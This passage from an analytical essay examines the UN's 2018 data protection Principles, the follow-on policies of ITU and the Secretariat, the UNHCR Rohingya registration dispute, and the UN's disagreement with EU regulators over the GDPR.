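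Other omissions are harder to excuse, because they weaken protection and the wider scope does not explain them. A rule on automated decisions matters more in a text that covers refugee registers, where software might decide whether a family qualifies for aid. Rules on sensitive data also matter more, because a UN clinic's records are at least as sensitive as anything a phone company is likely to supply. Without a definition of consent, an organization could count a signature given in exchange for food as consent. The need for 30 members to agree may partly explain these omissions, since each extra detail gave someone another reason to object.

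The Principles partly make up for the loss of the re-identification rule because they apply again as soon as someone can link a coded phone record to its owner, who is then identifiable. However, they omit the note's explanation of how to judge whether such a link is reasonably likely. An agency that wrongly decides its coded records are anonymous may treat the whole text as optional.

The Principles drop most of the detail about the assessment. Organizations should still carry out "risk-benefit assessments or equivalent assessments", and should now do so throughout the processing cycle, not only before a new or changed use. But the Principles do not specify who should take part, which harms to consider, or what to do if the risks outweigh the benefits.

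Some changes strengthen protection. Unlike the note, the Principles rule out incompatible uses and storage beyond the original purpose, although an agency can avoid these limits by defining its purposes broadly at the start. The Principles also provide for giving people information about access, correction and deletion, which the note did not.

The specialists had disagreed about group privacy well before the final text. *Personally Identifiable Information is perfectly adequate* (2017), a post by LIRNEasia's member of the advisory group for the joint session of April 2017, argued that only information identifying a person needed "hard protection". The writer saw no need to define sensitive data and thought "collective privacy" stretched an individual right too far. The writer also argued that nobody could obtain consent from a group whose members had little in common beyond being in the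 same place, and that group rights would make it impossible to target welfare at the people who needed it. The writer acknowledged that the session might change this view.

The point about consent is good, but it does not resolve the problem. An agency does not need the collective consent of a group of herders before it asks whether a map would help someone attack them. It can also target welfare and still check whether the list of recipients could put them in danger.

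The Principles end up between these positions. They have no category of sensitive data, as LIRNEasia's member wanted, but an organization may use the Principles "where appropriate" as a benchmark for non-personal data in a context that puts individuals or groups at risk. The map of the herders' movements would qualify. Necessity, security and the transfer test would make sense for the map, but consent and access requests would not, because it has no data subjects. Organizations have less discretion under a separate sentence, which states that they "should exercise caution" with any data about vulnerable or marginalized groups. The Secretariat's own data protection policy later covered non-personal data in sensitive contexts (United Nations, 2024).

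## What force the Principles have and how they have been applied

In the decision that UN CEB recorded, the High-Level Committee on Management called the Principles the "minimum standard of protection" across the UN system. The weaker text on UN CEB's website only "encouraged" organizations to adhere to the Principles and left them free to decide whether to issue detailed policies. The two statements are consistent if the Principles set the minimum that an agency's privacy policy should contain but do not require the agency to write one.

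The Principles also provide no body to supervise compliance and no remedy for breaches. A refugee served by a UN agency with no privacy policy could cite them in a complaint, but nobody would have a duty to answer it.

There are good reasons for some of this. WHO handles patients' records during epidemics, while much of the data held by ITU, the telecommunications agency, concerns staff, conference delegates and suppliers, so one detailed code would suit neither. The committee also could not place a regulator above the agencies, and their immunity rules out oversight by national regulators. The committee called the Principles "a first step", and a short text that 30 members could accept in 2018 was arguably better than a strict one that would have taken years to negotiate.

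Nothing requires a second step, and the agencies with the weakest rules are probably the least likely to adopt stronger ones voluntarily.

Legal independence explains why there is no common regulator, but not why the committee didn't ask for reports. At the same Paris session, the committee asked its task force on staff welfare to report at the next meeting on how far organizations had carried out agreed measures. It made no such request about privacy and set no deadline for writing policies.

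### The COVID-19 statement

On 18 November 2020, sixteen signatories, including WHO, UNHCR and WFP, issued a statement on the use of data in the pandemic. According to the United Nations announcement, the Privacy Policy Group developed the statement. Contact tracing and phone location data could help limit the spread of the virus, but the signatories worried that emergency surveillance would become standard practice.

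The UN's *Joint Statement on Data Protection and Privacy in the COVID-19 Response* sets five minimum conditions for UN organizations' own work. Their use of data should be lawful, limited in scope and time, and proportionate to a specified purpose in the pandemic response. They should keep data confidential and secure, then delete it. They should do due diligence and assess risks before exchanging data. They should be transparent. Their use of data should also be subject to "any applicable mechanisms and procedures" for checking that it is justified and stopping it when the need ends.

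The stopping rule adds to the Principles, which limit how long an agency keeps data but do not require it to consider whether a whole programme should end. But the word "applicable" weakens the rule, because an organization without an applicable mechanism does not have to create one.

Global Pulse co-chaired the group and may well have shaped the passage on data from phones, banking and social media, but the text as a whole is the group's work.

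### ITU's policy

Five years after the committee approved the Principles, ITU adopted a data protection policy expressly to bring its work into line with them (ITU 2023). The policy copies much of the Principles' wording but usually changes "should" to "shall".

It also fills several gaps. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed. Sensitive data, including data on health, biometrics and migration status, must have additional safeguards. ITU must sign a written agreement before it transfers personal data to a third party, whereas under the Principles an organization need only satisfy itself about the recipient. The Principles let organizations identify further legal bases, and ITU's include contracts, legal claims and "an overriding legitimate interest of ITU", which is nearly as open as the clause it replaced.

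People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and can object to its use. The request goes to the ITU official who makes decisions about that data. Anyone dissatisfied with the answer can ask ITU's Secretary-General for a review. The Secretary-General's response is final unless the person has some other recourse, as staff may. ITU can reject a request because of "the discharge of ITU's mandate and functions", which could cover almost anything it does.

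ITU's policy excludes anonymised data altogether, so it does not adopt the suggestion that the Principles could also serve as a benchmark for risky non-personal data.

### The Secretariat's 2024 policy

On 13 March 2024 Secretary-General António Guterres issued a binding data protection policy for the UN Secretariat. One of its purposes is to implement the Principles (United Nations, 2024). The policy first appeared under the symbol ST/SGB/2024/1, but its library record now gives ST/SGB/2024/3 (United Nations, 2024).

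Suppose a Secretariat office in a conflict area wants to use an AI system to sort requests for help from thousands of displaced families. The head of the office is normally the "data steward", the person responsible for the data. The steward needs at least one of seven legal bases:

- the person's freely given, specific and informed consent;
- an agreement with the person, or with someone else for the person's benefit;
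- the person's vital interests, or a child's best interests;
- investigations, audits, legal claims or the administration of justice;
- a mandate from an intergovernmental body, or functions under the UN Charter or UN rules;
- obligations under an agreement with a third party that protects the data at least as well as the policy does;
- an overriding legitimate interest of the UN.

The office would probably rely on its mandate as the ground for processing. This ground is slightly stricter than the one in the Principles, because the processing must be "necessary" to perform the mandate, while the Principles only require it to be based on the mandate.

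Next, the steward records what data the office will use, how and why. Each office must repeat this review at least every three years. This project also needs an impact assessment because it uses AI, it involves a large amount of personal data, and the requests are likely to reveal ethnic origin or migration status, which the policy treats as sensitive. The policy also requires an assessment when a project makes significant decisions without human review, merges data sets, or uses non-personal data that could put a group at risk.

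Read literally, the AI trigger for an assessment is very broad. UN bodies were already using neural machine translation in 2018, so an office that used it to translate a letter containing someone's name might need an assessment. An office that applied the trigger literally could spend much of its time assessing harmless cases. Otherwise, it would have to decide for itself which uses of AI count.

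The assessment covers "potential risks, harms and benefits", a phrase also found in ITU's policy. The phrase resembles the name of Global Pulse's assessment tool and restores the word "harms", which the Principles had left out. The assessment also restores some of the method of the 2017 guidance note, including effects on groups, proportionality and the option of not using the data. This looks like Global Pulse's influence, though by 2024 the phrase was common enough among UN privacy staff that the drafters could have taken it from elsewhere.

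The older note called for a diverse assessment team, with a representative of the affected people where practical. The 2024 policy leaves this out. The steward does the assessment, may consult the Chief Data Protection and Privacy Officer, and then decides whether to go ahead.

The Secretary-General appoints that officer, whose post is new. The officer reports directly to the Secretary-General, advises offices, develops training and monitors compliance. Internal auditors may also check compliance "from time to time". The job notice *Data Protection and Privacy Officer* shows that by early 2025 the Secretariat was recruiting staff for an Office of Data Protection and Privacy.

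### What happens to a complaint

If the system gives a family a low priority and the mother wants to know what it recorded about her, she has to send a request on a standard form and show that it is "well founded". She can ask whether the office made a significant decision about her automatically, and can ask it to correct, delete or stop using her data. The policy does not entitle her to have a person review the decision.

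The steward who decides on the request also runs the office the requester is complaining about. The steward has no deadline for answering and gives reasons for a refusal only "whenever possible and appropriate".

The grounds for refusal are broad. A steward must refuse, with no review, if a body such as the Security Council directly determines how the data are used. A steward may also refuse if the data serve any of twelve purposes, from legal advice to human rights investigations. Many of these make sense. For example, someone under investigation for war crimes should not be able to obtain a witness's file. But even outside the twelve, the steward has discretion to grant or refuse a request, and can refuse one that is "too onerous" for the office's resources or would frustrate other overriding interests of the UN.

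If the steward refuses, the mother normally has 30 days to ask for a review by the Data Protection and Privacy Committee. The Secretary-General's chief of staff appoints its members from Secretariat staff, and the Chief Officer chairs it. The committee must be independent and impartial, but its chair may have advised the office on the project under review. The committee can only make a recommendation, and the Under-Secretary-General for Management Strategy, Policy and Compliance makes the final decision.

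A staff member may be able to appeal through the UN's internal justice system. The mother is not staff, so any further challenge depends on a contract she is unlikely to have or on a separate rule from the Secretary-General. She is still better off than under the Principles alone, because there is a form for her request, an office that must record it, and a second group of people who will review it.

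The policy gives Global Pulse no role. OICT, which worked with Global Pulse on drafting the Principles, sets the technical safeguards. Global Pulse presumably has to follow the policy like the rest of the Secretariat, except in work it runs through UNDP or UNOPS.

### The Rohingya registration

UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and that June they began jointly registering Rohingya refugees. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services. Bangladesh also sent refugees' details to Myanmar, the country they had fled, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent at least 830,000 names, and Myanmar had reportedly agreed to accept about 42,000 people.

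Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) concluded that UNHCR had failed to obtain free and informed consent in some cases. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said that staff told them they had to register to get the card and did not mention sharing data with Myanmar. One of them, who could read English, later found the box for sharing ticked "yes" on his English-only receipt. The remaining refugee was asked, but did not think he could refuse and still get the card. Twenty-one of the 24 went into hiding after their names appeared on lists of people cleared for return, although Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back.

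UNHCR gave a very different account the same day. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), it said that staff asked each family separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed the family's answer at least twice and explained that refusing would not affect aid. It added that families that refused received the same services as everyone else.

Only 24 of some 880,000 refugees were interviewed, most of them already cleared for return, so the interviews cannot show how often officers failed to ask. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had agreed, but not how many had refused. It could have strengthened its case by publishing that number. With a real choice, many refugees would probably have refused, since some had protested in 2018 partly because they feared this use of their data.

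UNHCR's own statements provide evidence that does not depend on refugees' memories. The agency acknowledged that it had not done a "full-fledged" impact assessment before signing the agreement, although it had done several risk assessments. It also accepted that a more thorough explanation might have helped some refugees. During the registration, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation", though the agency later complained that Reuters had quoted the official selectively.

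Human Rights Watch judged UNHCR by the agency's own policy, which requires an impact assessment before data transfers that might weaken protection and an explanation in a language people understand. The Principles were adopted after UNHCR signed the agreement but before Bangladesh began, in 2019, to send lists that drew on the joint registration. A case based on them would have been weaker, because UNHCR could have relied on its mandate instead of consent, and its risk assessments might have counted as "equivalent". But the transfer test would have been harder to pass, because UNHCR knew that Bangladesh would share the data with the government the refugees had fled.

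Neither text gave the refugees an independent body that could settle the dispute. Human Rights Watch recommended that an independent body supervise the impact assessments, and that donors insist on this and on annual audits.

A second dispute began in 2025. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reported that 300 to 400 families, many of them in Bangladesh since the early 1990s, had lost food aid after refusing to give biometric data. The families said they had also lost access to clinics. In Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list*, UNHCR said that health facilities remained open to all refugees and that it did not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar.

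Bangladesh has since sought wider access to the data. Its Election Commission wants to use the refugees' fingerprints to keep them off the voter roll, but in August 2025 it was still waiting for UNHCR to give it access, according to bdnews24.com's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025). UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* describes a new arrangement, due to start in 2026, that will give access to the commission, the immigration department and other authorities.

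UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* warns refugees that they may be deregistered and lose protection and aid if they refuse to let the agencies process their data. This is at least more candid than a consent form, which would present the exchange as a free choice. Bangladesh has assured UNHCR that it will not pass the data to Myanmar.

Under the Principles, refugees' fingerprints can be used to check voter rolls only if that use is compatible with the purpose for which the refugees gave them. If that purpose was aid, the use seems incompatible, but UNHCR could argue that identity management was part of the registration from the start. UNHCR assessed the arrangement itself and found it in line with UN standards and its own privacy rules.

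### Relations with the EU after 2018

The UN and the EU agree that the GDPR does not apply directly to UN organizations. They disagree about how it applies to the companies, charities and public bodies in Europe that send data to those organizations. *The GDPR and International Organizations*, a scholarly article, describes a contrary view on direct application, which is that the regulation's own scope and any immunities should decide whether it applies. On this view, the lack of an explicit exemption for international organizations counts against the UN's position.

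European senders of personal data must follow EU transfer rules, so they often ask UN agencies to accept conditions. United Nations (2022) called this an attempt at "indirect regulation" that breaches the UN's immunities. It asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for guidelines assuring the UN's partners that they would not risk penalties. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46(2)(a)*, the legal scholar Christopher Kuner had made the narrower criticism that an earlier draft of the Board's guidance did not mention immunities from domestic law.

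In a February 2024 letter to the Board (United Nations, *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law*, 2024), UN Legal Counsel Miguel de Serpa Soares rejected draft contract clauses that would let individuals enforce GDPR rights against UN organizations under a country's domestic law. He also objected to a model agreement for data transfers from EU institutions, partly because of its provisions on oversight and redress.

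The Board's chair replied in May that senders must comply with EU law, but pointed out that the clauses were an early draft, that international organizations had asked for them, and that nobody would have to use them (Talus, 2024). De Serpa Soares had anticipated the last point, arguing that European partners would insist on the clauses once they existed. That seems likely, since a company worried about fines will usually prefer a contract that the European Commission has approved.

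In Talus's letter, the Board accepts that bodies other than national regulators and courts can provide independent oversight and redress for an international organization. A UN agency could therefore, in principle, meet this requirement without giving up its immunity. But it would need a body more independent than the Secretariat's advisory committee, whose recommendations a senior manager can reject.

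The Principles seem to have played little part in these talks, although the committee's chair had expected them to help. Neither the UN's 2022 comments nor its 2024 letter mentions them by name. Both refer only to the UN's internal rules in general, and their main argument is immunity, which does not depend on the Principles.

In July 2025 the European Commission found for the first time that an international organization, the European Patent Organisation, protects data as well as the EU does. *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos* (2025) announced the decision, which allows data to flow to the organization much more freely. The European Patent Organisation is not part of the UN, but its case shows that an international organization can obtain such a decision.

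### Compliance and the state of the group

Evidence on compliance is thin, partly because the Principles contain no reporting provision. There appears to be no public count of how many organizations have written them into their own rules. Most of what organizations publish concerns policies and training. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, reported in about 2024 that it had its own policy, an oversight committee under its chief economist, webinars and a planned online course. These measures are useful, but they do not show whether field offices follow the rules, for example by deleting files on time.

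The little evidence from inside an agency is less encouraging. A former senior UNHCR official told Human Rights Watch in 2021 that the agency had no procedures to enforce its data policy and that impact assessments "are generally not conducted". This is one unnamed person's account and may be out of date. But UNHCR had one of the older data policies in the UN system, so there is little reason to assume agencies with newer ones were doing better.

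The Privacy Policy Group still exists, at least formally. An undated UN CEB page names Global Pulse and OICT as its co-chairs and mentions no revision of the Principles. ITU's *Data protection and privacy*, a web page with a banner for the agency's 160th anniversary in 2025, describes ITU as a member. The group's most recent work mentioned on the ITU page is the COVID-19 statement of November 2020.
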